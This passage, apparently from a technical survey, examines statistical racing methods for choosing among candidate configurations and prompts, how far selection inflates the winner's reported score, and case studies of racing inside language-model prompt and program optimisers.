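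This is good evidence that F-Race loses little by eliminating early, at least on this task. A non-significant difference doesn't prove equality, either here or between two survivors, but a large gap would probably have shown up in the 10,000 paired results. The significance tests are less conclusive than they look, because all 1,000 trials reshuffled the same 400 problems and so weren't independent. Birattari and colleagues also didn't report how large F-Race's advantage was.

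The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correction, because F-Race and the Bonferroni race differ in both the correction and the use of ranks, and the two $t$-test races weren't compared on held-out data. The experiment also measures how good the chosen configuration was, not how often the race dropped the best one. F-Race could have dropped the best configuration in many trials and still done well by choosing one nearly as good. Birattari and colleagues declined to claim that F-Race was generally superior to other races.

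### Why practitioners accept uncorrected tests

Someone tuning an algorithm usually cares about regret, and a corrected test can increase it. Dropping a candidate frees evaluations for the others. False eliminations mainly remove candidates close to the leader, so they tend to add little regret, while keeping 250 bad candidates leaves too few evaluations to choose well among the good ones. In irace, losing one good candidate matters even less if a similar one remains as a parent. The irace developers advise against corrections for these reasons.

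On this view, the significance level controls how quickly the race eliminates candidates, and a user can adjust it like any other setting. Pérez Cáceres, López-Ibáñez and Stützle treat it this way in *An Analysis of Parameters of irace*, where they study five settings, including the choice of test and its confidence level.

The significance level is hard to set well. *Racing with a Fixed Budget and a Self-Adaptive Significance Level* (Branke and Elomari, 2013) points out that it affects both how long F-Race runs and how well it finds the best candidate. The race may drop the best candidate on weak evidence if the level is too high, and it drops hardly any candidates and spreads its budget evenly if the level is too low. Either mistake can raise the chance of choosing the wrong candidate. The best setting depends on the budget and on how far apart the candidates are, which the user doesn't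 know beforehand.

Branke and Elomari's solution is to start with a high significance level. If only one candidate remains before the budget runs out, the race goes back to the first elimination, lowers the level and tests again. It keeps all its results, and a candidate dropped too early can return. In simulations with known true values and a strict budget, this did significantly better than F-Race with even the best fixed level. Some of the advantage presumably comes from using evaluations that an ordinary race leaves unused when it ends early. The result still shows that 0.05 is not automatically the right level for choosing a good candidate.

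### Procedures with explicit guarantees

Some procedures do limit the probability of losing the best candidate over a whole race. The simplest guarantee to derive is that of Maron and Moore's Hoeffding race. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, there are $m$ candidates, and the race will use at most $N$ items. After $n$ items, put an interval around each candidate's average with half-width

$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mN/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

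By Hoeffding's inequality, each interval misses the candidate's true performance with probability at most $\alpha/(mN)$. The race computes at most $mN$ intervals, so the probability that any of them misses is at most $\alpha$. If none misses, the best candidate's interval can't lie entirely below another's, so the race can't drop it. With $\alpha=0.05$, the best candidate therefore survives with probability at least 95%. F-Race's tests at the 5% level don't guarantee this, though they may seem to.

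The proof assumes that scores lie within a known range and that items are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The engineer must also fix the candidates and the maximum number of items before seeing any results. irace's later rounds don't meet this last condition, because irace generates new candidates from results on some instances and then reuses those instances. The proof holds whether or not the candidates share items. Because the intervals hold for all candidates at once, they also hold for the winner, so the probability that its score exceeds its true performance by more than $\varepsilon_n$ is at most 5%.

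The intervals are wide. With 100 prompts and a maximum of 1,000 messages, $\varepsilon_n$ is still 8.7 percentage points after the last message, so the race can drop only prompts that trail by more than 17 points. An uncorrected paired test on the same 1,000 messages would drop a prompt that trailed by between 1.1 and 2.8 points, given the variances Hu and Tang measured. Some later races use an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance to give narrower intervals when scores vary little.

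Statisticians and computer scientists study the same problem under the name best-arm identification, where an "arm" is a candidate and "pulling" it means scoring it once. In the fixed-confidence version, the user sets an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$, and the procedure runs until it can identify the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$. Successive elimination, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour introduced, works much like a Hoeffding race but needs no maximum number of items. It assigns the intervals after item $t$ a share of $\delta$ proportional to $1/t^2$. These shares never total more than $\delta$, so the guarantee holds however long the race lasts. With 100 prompts, dividing $\delta$ this way widens the interval after 1,000 items from 8.7 points to about 10.6.

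The theorem assumes independent, bounded scores and a single best candidate. The number of items needed to eliminate a candidate grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is its distance from the best, so halving the distance quadruples that number. If two candidates tie for best, the race may never end. The usual remedy is to accept any candidate within a chosen distance of the best. The guarantee then limits regret, which is often what the engineer wants, instead of false elimination.

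In the **fixed-budget** setting, the user sets the number of evaluations, and the procedure is designed to minimize the probability of error. Successive halving splits the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round, without a significance test. With 100 prompts and 7,000 evaluations, each of seven rounds gets 1,000. The engineer tries all 100 prompts on 10 messages each, then 50 prompts on 20 messages each, then 25 on 40, and so on, until the last two prompts get 500 each.

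Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that with $m$ arms and a budget of $T$ pulls, the probability of missing the best arm is at most

$$3\log_2 m\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8H\log_2 m}\right),\qquad H=\max_{i\ge2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the distance between the best arm and the $i$-th best. The theorem again assumes independent scores between 0 and 1 and a single best arm. The user also needs to know the gaps to calculate the bound, and in practice no one does.

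If one prompt is 5 points better than 99 others, $H$ is 40,000, and the formula requires about 13 million evaluations to bring the bound on the error below 5%. With 7,000 evaluations, the bound is greater than 1, so it gives no information. The actual risk is lower but still substantial. If the difference between two prompts again has a variance of 0.1 per item, the best prompt has about a 24% chance of finishing in the worse half after the first 10 messages. The theorem is most useful for showing how the error falls as the budget grows. In their simulated races, Vermetten and colleagues found that successive halving, like racing, was much more reliable than running each candidate a few times.

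S-Race and SPRINT-Race, by Zhang, Georgiopoulos and Anagnostopoulos, compare candidates on several scores, such as accuracy and running cost. Candidate A dominates candidate B on an item if A is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Both methods aim to keep a candidate A if no other candidate B dominates A more often than A dominates B.

For each pair of candidates, S-Race counts how often each dominates the other and applies a sign test, like the one in Chiarandini's example. It uses a version of the Holm correction to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false rejection among the comparisons it makes together. It doesn't limit the probability of keeping a dominated candidate.

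SPRINT-Race replaces the sign test with Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows repeated looks at the data. The user specifies an indifference zone, within which two candidates count as equivalent, and a Bonferroni correction covers all the pairs. This limits the overall probability of either dropping a non-dominated candidate or keeping a clearly dominated one. Both methods assume independent items and consider how often a candidate wins, not by how much. With a single score, they would therefore prefer a prompt that wins 60% of the time by 1 point and loses 40% of the time by 5 points.

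| Procedure | Error controlled | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One Friedman test | Rejecting when no candidates differ, at about 5% | Independent items; enough of them for the chi-squared approximation |
| F-Race, and irace with default settings | None at a stated rate over the whole race | Each test assumes independent items; ranks must agree with averages for the choice to maximise true performance |
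| Bonferroni-corrected $t$-tests | Any false rejection among the comparisons at one step | Independent items; roughly normal differences |
| Hoeffding race | Dropping the best candidate at any point | Independent items; bounded scores; candidates and maximum number of items fixed in advance |
| Successive elimination (fixed confidence) | Dropping the best candidate at any point | Independent, bounded scores; a single best candidate, or a tolerance for near-ties |
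| Successive halving (fixed budget) | Missing the best candidate, with a bound that depends on unknown gaps | Independent, bounded scores; a single best candidate |
| S-Race | Any false rejection among the comparisons made together | Independent items; "better" means dominating more often |
| SPRINT-Race | Dropping a non-dominated candidate or keeping a clearly dominated one | Independent items; differences outside the indifference zone; "better" means dominating more often |

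## How much the winning score is inflated after a race

Most of these procedures limit the risk of losing the best candidate, but none makes the winner's average an unbiased estimate of its true performance. Even a race that always picks the best candidate can overstate how well it performs, because the winner's average still includes the results that let it survive.

### Dropping 99 prompts after 50 items

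Take the 100 prompts that are all right 70% of the time. The engineer tests each one on a different set of 50 messages, keeps the one with the highest score and drops the other 99. Because the prompts are equally good, this choice can't be wrong. The engineer then tests the winner on 350 more messages and reports its average score over all 400.

After 50 messages, the leader's score is on average 16.3 points too high. The 350 new messages played no part in the choice, so the score on them averages the true 70%. The inflation of the pooled score, in percentage points, is therefore

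$$\frac{50\times16.3+350\times0}{400}\approx2.0.$$

| What the engineer reports | Average inflation (points) | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 100 scores on 50 messages each | 16.3 | 5,000 |
| The best of 100 scores on 400 messages each | 5.7 | 40,000 |
| The early leader's score on all 400 of its messages | 2.0 | 5,350 |
| The early leader's score on its 350 new messages | 0 | 5,350 |

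Dropping 99 prompts after 50 messages takes about an eighth as many tests as running every prompt on all 400, and it inflates the winning score about a third as much. The inflation is smaller because only luck on the first 50 messages can help decide the winner, whereas luck on any of the 400 can when every prompt gets the full test.

The score on the 350 new messages is unbiased but has a standard error of 2.4 points. Including the first 50 messages lowers the standard error only to about 2.2 points and adds a bias of 2.0 points.

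A race normally uses the same messages for every prompt, which makes all these figures smaller. If the difference between two prompts has a variance of 0.1 per item, as in earlier examples, the inflation is 7.9 points after 50 messages, 2.8 points if every prompt gets 400 messages, and 1.0 point for the early leader's pooled score.

F-Race would seldom drop 99 of 100 equally good prompts after 50 messages. Even with repeated testing, many races would use up the budget of 5,350 evaluations with all 100 prompts remaining. Each prompt would then have been scored on about 53 messages, and the top score would be about 7.7 points too high if all prompts were scored on the same messages, or 15.8 points if each had its own.

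When some prompts are bad, the race drops them and tests the rest on more messages. In Birattari and colleagues' experiment, F-Race ended with about eight candidates, each tested on 78 instances. If eight equally good prompts remained after running on the same 78 messages, the top one's score would be about 3.6 points too high.

Successive halving uses no significance test, so it drops candidates even when they are equally good. The original version ranks candidates only on results from the current round, as *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) notes. Successive rejects, a similar method that drops one candidate at a time, keeps earlier results in each survivor's average.

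With 100 equally good prompts and 7,000 evaluations, the last two prompts in successive halving get 500 fresh messages each. The winner's score from that round alone is about 1.2 points too high, because it is the better of two. If the engineer adds the winner's results from the six earlier rounds, the inflation rises to about 2.1 points, because the winner had to finish in the top half of each of those rounds. Spreading the 7,000 evaluations evenly would give each prompt 70 messages and inflate the winning score by 13.7 points. All these figures assume that each prompt is tested on separate messages.

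### What determines the size

For two candidates, one formula covers most of the answer. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between them and $\tau$ the standard error of the measured difference. If the errors are roughly normal, the winner's score overstates its own true performance by an average of

$$\tau\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. That height is 0.40 when the candidates are equal and falls towards zero as the gap grows. More items reduce $\tau$, as does a stronger correlation between the candidates' errors.

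Adding candidates increases the inflation, but slowly. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove an upper bound that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. For scores between 0 and 1, their argument limits the average inflation with $m$ candidates and $n$ items each to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2n}},$$

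however the candidates' errors are correlated. For 100 prompts and 400 messages the limit is 7.6 points, compared with 5.7 in the example. Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 raises it by only 41%.

For a given set of errors, the winning score is inflated most when all the candidates are equally good, because the one with the largest error then always wins. When their true performance differs, a candidate with a smaller error can win instead, which makes the inflation smaller.

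### When the inflation builds up

de la Pena and colleagues also split the inflation into contributions from successive items. Suppose equal candidates all answer the same items, one at a time. Let $u_k$ be candidate $k$'s total error so far and $Y_k$ its error on the next item. The selection premium is

$$\pi(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k(u_k+Y_k)\big]-\max_k u_k .$$

The premium is how much higher the top total will be, on average, if the engineer waits for one more item before picking a leader. It is largest when the candidates are tied, and zero when the leader is so far ahead that no single item could change who leads. The winner's expected total error is the sum of the expected premiums over all the items.

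With normal errors, the premium at item $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{i}-\sqrt{i-1}$, so the first fraction $\alpha$ of the items produces a fraction $\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the total. This also holds approximately for other error distributions when there are many items. In the running example, 50 messages are an eighth of 400, and $\sqrt{1/8}$ is 35%, so choosing after 50 leaves 35% of the 5.7 points, or 2.0, as calculated above. To halve the inflation, the engineer would have to choose a prompt after 100 messages.

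de la Pena and colleagues conclude that selection bias is mainly a small-sample phenomenon, and that most of it accumulates over roughly the first $\sqrt n$ items. For equal candidates, their own formula implies otherwise. With 400 items, the first 20 produce only 22% of the total. The premium does fall to a tenth of its initial value by item 26, but three-quarters of the total still comes after item 25, because so many items follow. Their description fits better when one candidate is clearly best and soon pulls ahead.

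A clear leader also changes the case for eliminating candidates early. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact inflation for two models with independent right-or-wrong results on 500 tasks each. The first column of figures below shows those results. The second shows what the two-candidate formula gives for a race that drops the loser after 50 tasks and runs the winner on 450 more.

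| True accuracies | Inflation if both models do 500 tasks | Inflation if the loser drops out after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50.5% | 1.25 points | 0.40 points |
| 50% and 60% | 0.008 points | 0.24 points |

Early elimination removes two-thirds of the inflation when the models are nearly equal. When they are 10 points apart, it makes the inflation about 30 times larger, though still small. This is because the choice after 50 tasks still depends partly on luck, whereas after 500 the better model almost always wins. With early elimination at this gap, the larger problem is that the race keeps the worse model about 16% of the time, which lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

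### Dropped candidates score too low

A race also biases the scores of the candidates it drops. Suppose the engineer picks one of the 100 equal prompts before the race and tracks its score. The prompt wins 1% of the time, and its pooled score is then 2.0 points too high on average. The other 99% of the time, it drops out after 50 messages with a score that averages 0.16 points too low. Over all races, its final score averages 0.14 points too low.

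Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this downward bias affects every candidate under two conditions. The procedure must tend to give more tests to candidates with higher averages, and when a candidate isn't chosen for the next test, its results must not influence which of the others is chosen. The bias arises because a candidate with unlucky early results gets fewer tests, so its average stays low, while extra tests move a lucky candidate's average back towards the truth.

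In their smallest example, two candidates each answer one item, and the one that did better answers another, with ties going to the first candidate. If both are right 70% of the time, the first candidate's final score is on average 7.4 percentage points too low, and the second's is 3.2 points too low.

The theorem covers a candidate named in advance, at a time fixed in advance. An engineer usually wants the score of whichever candidate won, when the race happened to stop. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, criticise Nie and colleagues' title as misleading for practitioners for this reason. They separate three sources of bias:

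- **Sampling.** Giving more tests to candidates that are doing well biases averages downward.
- **Stopping.** Ending the experiment sooner when results are good biases them upward. If the engineer tests a prompt that is right 70% of the time until its first correct answer, the share of correct answers averages 83%.
- **Choosing.** Reporting the candidate that did best also biases the reported average upward.

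For a candidate named in advance, they give an exact expression,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_k]-v_k=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat v_k,N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of items on which candidate $k$ ran. The average is too low if candidates with high averages end up with more items, and too high if they end up with fewer.

A race usually combines all three, so the net direction of the bias isn't obvious. Shin and colleagues showed that the average of the candidate reported by lil'UCB, a best-arm method, is always biased upward. lil'UCB always tests the candidate with the highest average plus an allowance for uncertainty, and stops when one candidate has had far more tests than the others.

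Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that in successive halving, as for prompt 17, a candidate's average over all its rounds is too high if it wins, too low if it loses, and too low overall.

The last stage of a race resembles a test between two candidates that stops as soon as the difference in their averages crosses a threshold. When such a test ends with a winner, the winner's average is biased upward and the loser's downward, whether or not the winner is really better. The measured gap therefore exaggerates the true one.

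These theorems establish the direction of the bias but not its size. They also assume that candidates' results are independent of each other, which isn't true when candidates share items.

Clinical trials provide more evidence on the size of the inflation. In a drop-the-losers trial, doctors start with several treatments, discard the worst at each stage and compare the last one with a control. *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) simulated trials with two rounds of selection and compared them with single-round trials that used the same number of patients. With five or six treatments, two rounds were clearly more likely to find the best one. But the usual pooled estimate of the chosen treatment's effect was biased upward, because it includes the data that led to the choice. In simulations where no treatment worked, the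 bias grew with the number of treatments, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect well under 95% of the time. The estimate from the final stage's data alone was unbiased.

*Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* shows that, at the moment of selection, a treatment's average bias when dropped is its bias when selected multiplied by $-P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is its probability of selection. For the 100 prompts this is $-16.3/99$, the 0.16-point understatement found above, which is small because it is spread over 99 losers.

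*Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates* simulated trials and reanalysed real ones, and found that selection bias is often small in practice. The bias tended to be larger when selection came early and rested on few events. The leading prompt's score is likewise 16 points too high at the moment of selection, and the 350 messages that follow reduce the inflation to 2 points. A race that eliminates early and then stops does not get this reduction. The trials in that study also compared two arms at a time, whereas a prompt optimiser may compare a hundred prompts.

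### Overstating the winner and overstating the best

The figures so far measure inflation, which Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. Subtracting regret from inflation gives the global winner's curse, their term for the winner's score minus the best candidate's true performance.

The global version can't be negative on average if every candidate runs on the same number of items, but it can be after a race. Suppose one of the 100 prompts is truly 3.2 points better than the rest, and the engineer scores all of them on the same 50 messages, then scores only the leader on 350 more. The better prompt is the leader only about 8% of the time, so average regret is 2.9 points. On average, the pooled score is about 1 point above the chosen prompt's true score but about 1.9 points below the best prompt's.

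The reported score is lower than the best prompt's true performance, yet customers will still get worse answers than the score indicates. Berman and colleagues recommend the selective version for predicting how a chosen treatment will perform once deployed. They associate the global version with firms that test new options against a well-optimised default to find out whether any is an improvement.

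### Inflation measured in fixed pools

Two studies from 2026 measured the inflation in pools of language-model candidates that were complete before selection began. Both scored every candidate on the same items and picked the highest scorer, without running a race, so their figures are the baseline a race would have to improve on.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) used stored right-or-wrong results from two small open models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for pools of 105 to 111 prompts. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive, judge whether a sentence is subjective, and identify a news story's topic. The study resampled these results to repeat the selection many times, with up to 100 prompts and between 20 and 200 items.

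The inflation grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. On the subjectivity task, the top-scoring of 100 prompts tested on 100 items scored 8.8 points above its true accuracy. The normal approximation gives 11.5 points for 100 independent prompts that are each right 70% of the time.

The study also estimated how many independent candidates each pool was equivalent to. Two methods both gave estimates between about 1.5 and 3.5. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so much that it was worse than no correction.

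That figure is hard to reconcile with the 8.8 points. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of four independent candidates would score at most about 5 points too high on average. An inflation of 8.8 points would take about 15 independent candidates. The effective number may be a better measure of how similar the prompts' answers are than of how much the winning score is inflated.

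Prompts written by a language model appeared to be the least varied. Their ratio of effective to actual candidates was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. Group size probably explains part of this difference. An effective number can't be less than one, so the lowest reported ratio, 0.017, requires a group of at least 59 prompts. That leaves at most 52 prompts for the other two groups combined, and small groups tend to have higher ratios simply because they are small.

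Xu and colleagues estimated how much the top score was inflated on each of 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from each benchmark, found the winner on each set, and measured how much higher it scored there than on the full benchmark. After they rescaled these differences to the full number of tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. They also counted the systems in each benchmark's leading group, whose order couldn't be determined from the tasks.

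| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Estimated inflation (points) | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.9 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.1 | 2 |

The two Tau2-Bench rows, both from tests of customer-service agents, have the same numbers of tasks and systems, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 12. In telecom, one system scored 98% and was alone in its group, while in retail, five of the seven systems were too close to separate. The number of tasks also matters. More systems don't necessarily mean a larger estimate, since AlpacaEval 2 has the most systems in the table and one of the smaller estimates.

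As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.4 points across the 14 benchmarks. Picking a winner on half the tasks inflates its score about 1.4 times as much as picking on all of them, so the inflation on the full benchmarks is roughly 1.7 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, the drop was 2.0 points with 250 tasks in each half, which suggests about 1.4 points for all 500. A simulation modelled on the same benchmark, with known true scores, also gave 1.4. The 0.9 in the table therefore looks low. Two systems were tied at the top, so the 0.9 averages the estimates for first and second place. The estimate for first place alone is 1.1.

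Even 0.9 points is large compared with the gains on the leaderboard. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9. The estimates cover only luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. They leave out variation between runs of the same system and any extra inflation from developers adjusting their systems after seeing earlier scores.

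## Racing applied to prompts and programs written by language models

The prompts and systems in those two studies all existed before selection began. When software keeps writing new candidates during selection, the scores from one round influence what it writes in the next, so a lucky score can misdirect the search as well as put the wrong candidate first.

### The generate-and-select loop

A language model writes a batch of candidates. A scorer runs each one on a set of instances and averages the results. The search program keeps the best candidates and shows some of them to the model to combine or improve. One pass through these steps is called a generation. The engineer could keep ten prompts, have the model write ten more based on them, and then keep the best ten of the twenty.

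Most such systems run every new candidate on every instance. A race can replace that step without changing the rest of the system. It includes both old and new prompts, reuses the old prompts' stored results, and stops once ten prompts remain. The model still gets the same kind of request, but each generation usually needs fewer evaluations, so the same budget allows more generations.

*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this substitution in three existing search systems. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) and HiFo-Prompt each evolve one decision rule inside a fixed solver, while LLaMEA evolves complete optimisation algorithms. The test problems were bin packing with items that arrive one at a time, the travelling-salesman problem, flow-shop scheduling (ordering jobs that pass through a series of machines), and BBOB, a suite of 24 mathematical functions to minimise.

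| System and problem | Instances used in the search | Budget (evaluations) | Held-out instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, bin packing | 25 | 10,000 | Other problem sizes and bin capacities |
| EoH, travelling salesman | 64 | 6,400 | 29 problems from a public library |
| EoH, flow shop | 64 | 6,400 | A public benchmark |
| HiFo-Prompt, bin packing | 25 | 12,500 | As for EoH |
| HiFo-Prompt, travelling salesman | 64 | 16,000 | As for EoH |
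| HiFo-Prompt, flow shop | 64 | 16,000 | As for EoH |
| LLaMEA, BBOB | 72 | 14,400 | New versions of the functions, some with more dimensions |

AdaEva's racing version uses irace's default test, significance level and schedule, so it first tests after five instances and stops after two rounds without an elimination. It also stops when only as many candidates remain as the next generation needs. If it runs out of instances, it reuses them with new random seeds, as irace does.

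The other version uses successive halving but drops only about a fifth of the candidates each time. To cut 20 candidates to 10 with 64 instances available, it ranks the remaining candidates after about 5, 12, 27 and 64 instances.

Nguyen and colleagues compared both versions with four fixed rules, which ran every candidate on one instance, a quarter of the instances, half, or all. Every strategy had the same evaluation budget and the same starting candidates, and the researchers ran each search with five random seeds. At five points during the search, they ran each strategy's current best candidate on the held-out instances and ranked the six strategies.

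### Which strategies found better programs

Two open-weight coding models, Devstral and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote the candidates. Using each model with the seven pairings of system and problem gave 14 combinations. The counts below come from the average ranks on held-out instances.

| Strategy | Best average rank | In the top two |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter of the instances | 2 | 5 |
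| Half of the instances | 0 | 1 |
| All instances | 0 | 0 |
| Successive halving | 3 | 10 |
| Racing | 8 | 10 |

The racing version was in the top two in 13 combinations according to the paper's text, but in 10 according to its table. The 13 matches the number of combinations in which at least one of the two adaptive versions was in the top two, so the text may refer to that count. Running every candidate on every instance, the usual practice in these systems, was worst or second-worst in 11 combinations.

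Racing finished first in two of the three systems but did worse in EoH. Averaged over all the EoH searches, it ranked first after 40% and 60% of the budget but fourth at the end, when an engineer would normally take the result. In EoH's bin-packing searches, it ranked fifth of six with both models.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. In EoH's travelling-salesman searches with Devstral, the final program's tours on the largest held-out problems were typically 0.86% longer than the best known tours when the search used full evaluation, and 0.31% longer when it used racing. In flow-shop scheduling, the differences were often even smaller.

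### Why full evaluation usually did worse

Full evaluation gives the most precise scores but limits the search to few candidates. In EoH's travelling-salesman searches, each generation of ten new programs took 640 evaluations, so the budget allowed ten generations. Full evaluation needed nearly the whole budget to reach a level that the other strategies reached in the first third of it. In the Devstral searches, the two adaptive versions examined between 2.5 and 10.1 times as many candidates as full evaluation.

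A calculation for the engineer shows the trade-off. Suppose there is a budget of 5,000 evaluations and the prompts' true performance varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. All prompts face the same messages, and the difference between two prompts again has a variance of 0.1 per item. With the normal approximation, picking the highest score gives these averages:

| Prompts | Messages each | Winner's true performance above the average prompt (points) | Inflation (points) |
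|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 10 | 3.6 | 20 |

Testing 100 prompts instead of 10 leads to a better choice of prompt, even though each score is less reliable. It also makes the inflation in the winning score over ten times larger. An engineer who compared the two winning scores would think the larger search had gained about 6 points, when the real improvement is less than 1 point.

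With 500 prompts, the scores are too noisy and the choice gets worse. Noisy scores also hurt selection on BBOB, where programs' results varied widely across functions. Running each candidate on a single instance was the worst strategy with both models, and full evaluation came third.

The best fixed number of instances differed between problems and isn't known before the search starts, so it helps that a race doesn't need one. But Nguyen and colleagues count only evaluations in the budgets for this comparison, leaving out the cost of generating candidates with a language model, which is higher for a search that examines ten times as many.

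### How long the races ran

Nguyen and colleagues used the coefficient of concordance from the Friedman test to measure how similar the rankings of a fixed set of starting candidates were across instances. They compared this similarity with the number of instances on which the racing version ran each candidate.

| Problem | Concordance | Instances per candidate | Candidates that stopped after the first block |
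|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.00 | 7.0 | 93% |
| Travelling salesman | 0.03 | 12.5 | 74% |
| Flow shop | 0.61 | 19.3 | 46% |
| BBOB | 0.66 | 22.8 | 62% |

On bin packing, the candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, and the race quickly eliminated the weaker ones. The travelling-salesman races were also short, although the rankings hardly agreed across instances. The stopping rule probably explains this, because a race ends after two rounds without an elimination. With 20 candidates and five instances, the Friedman test rejects the hypothesis of no difference only if concordance reaches about 0.32, while random rankings average 0.2. A short race can therefore mean either that the evidence was clear or that the test detected no difference. Stopping early did little harm in the travelling-salesman races because the candidates' average results were almost identical.

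Replacing the Friedman test with a paired $t$-test made the chosen programs 2.4% worse on bin packing and 14.9% worse on BBOB, and changed results by less than 0.1% on the other two problems. These figures come from the search instances, not the held-out ones. The BBOB result is weak evidence against the $t$-test, because almost every change to the racing settings seemed to make results worse there. A significance level of 0.01 made the result 24% worse, while 0.005 made it very slightly better. All the comparisons share the same five runs with the default settings, so if those runs were lucky, every alternative would look bad.

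### What the held-out results leave out

This is good evidence that racing can use an evaluation budget well and return programs that do better on new instances. It doesn't show how much the winning scores were inflated, because neither the main results nor the appendices compare a program's score at selection with its score on new instances. The search-progress curves re-score each leader on the full search pool, which includes the instances used to choose it.

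Most of the held-out instances also come from a different distribution, so any drop in score would combine inflation with the effect of the changed problem, which can be large. In EoH's bin-packing searches with Devstral, on new problems like those in the search, the successive-halving version's gap from the theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 2.6% to 1.1% between the first and last checkpoints. On smaller problems with larger bins, the gap rose from 4.8% to 8.5%. All six strategies got worse on those smaller problems as the search went on.

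### Racing code and settings together

In *irace-evo*, Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025) extended irace so that each candidate pairs a parameter setting with a version of the program's code. In each round, a language model writes five new versions of one function, and irace races the pairs as usual. The model always starts from the user's original function, not an earlier rewrite, so mistakes don't build up from round to round.

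They tried this on a leading algorithm for packing items into bins of different sizes and costs. Each search was limited to 300 runs of the algorithm, and ten searches with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, inexpensive model, cost €1.57 in total. They describe no separate tuning instances, so the benchmark results may not come from held-out instances.

The ten searches gave very uneven results. On the largest problems in the class where bin costs rise fastest with size, six of the winning programs beat the original at least 86% of the time. The other four did so 32%, 11%, 2% and 0% of the time. Chacón Sartori and Blum describe the method as reliable, but a user who ran it once could easily have got one of those four. They single out two of the ten programs as the best across the benchmark, again selecting on the same results they report.

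A high win rate can also come with small gains. Among the larger problems for which the paper lists new best solutions, none of those solutions improved on the original algorithm's best by more than 0.02%.

### Racing inside prompt optimisers

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing among prompts as a fixed-budget problem. Its framework, TRIPLE, applies methods such as successive halving to prompts a model has already written. With 30 prompts and 150 evaluations, prompts chosen by successive halving had test accuracy that was on average 15% higher, in relative terms, than prompts chosen by trying every prompt five times. The average covers 12 of 47 tasks, picked to exclude those that were too easy or too hard. With 900 evaluations, all the methods did about equally well.

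They also tried a method that can drop a prompt after any evaluation, using it in an existing system that writes 30 prompts and picks one. On all 12 tasks, the method did better than testing every prompt equally, and it raised the average score from 59% to 66%.

*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) puts racing inside a full generate-and-select loop. It splits 300 development examples into ten blocks and tests the surviving prompts after each block. It uses a paired $t$-test at the 20% level, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and drops a prompt only if more than ten others are significantly better. The errors in these tests aren't independent, because a low chance score on one block hurts a prompt in every comparison. This weakens Zehle and colleagues' argument that losing the best prompt is very unlikely because several tests would have to be wrong at once.

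Racing saved 44% of evaluations on average. On a news-classification task, the same budget allowed over 70 generations with racing and about 19 without. On 500 held-out examples, the final prompts were 88.8% accurate with racing and 89.2% without. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 73.7% and 75.0%. Both differences are within one standard deviation over three runs, so they don't show that racing did harm, and they don't suggest that the extra generations helped. Racing's clearest benefit was that it found fairly good prompts sooner.

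CAPO beat three other optimisers in 11 of 15 comparisons, by up to 21 points. Racing doesn't explain the largest gains. Removing worked examples from the prompts lowered CAPO's accuracy on the mathematics task from 73.7% to 59.2%. Zehle and colleagues report test scores but not the winners' development scores, so inflation can't be calculated here either. CAPO's successor, *MO-CAPO* (2026), allocates evaluations differently, which let its search examine up to 5.7 times as many prompts.

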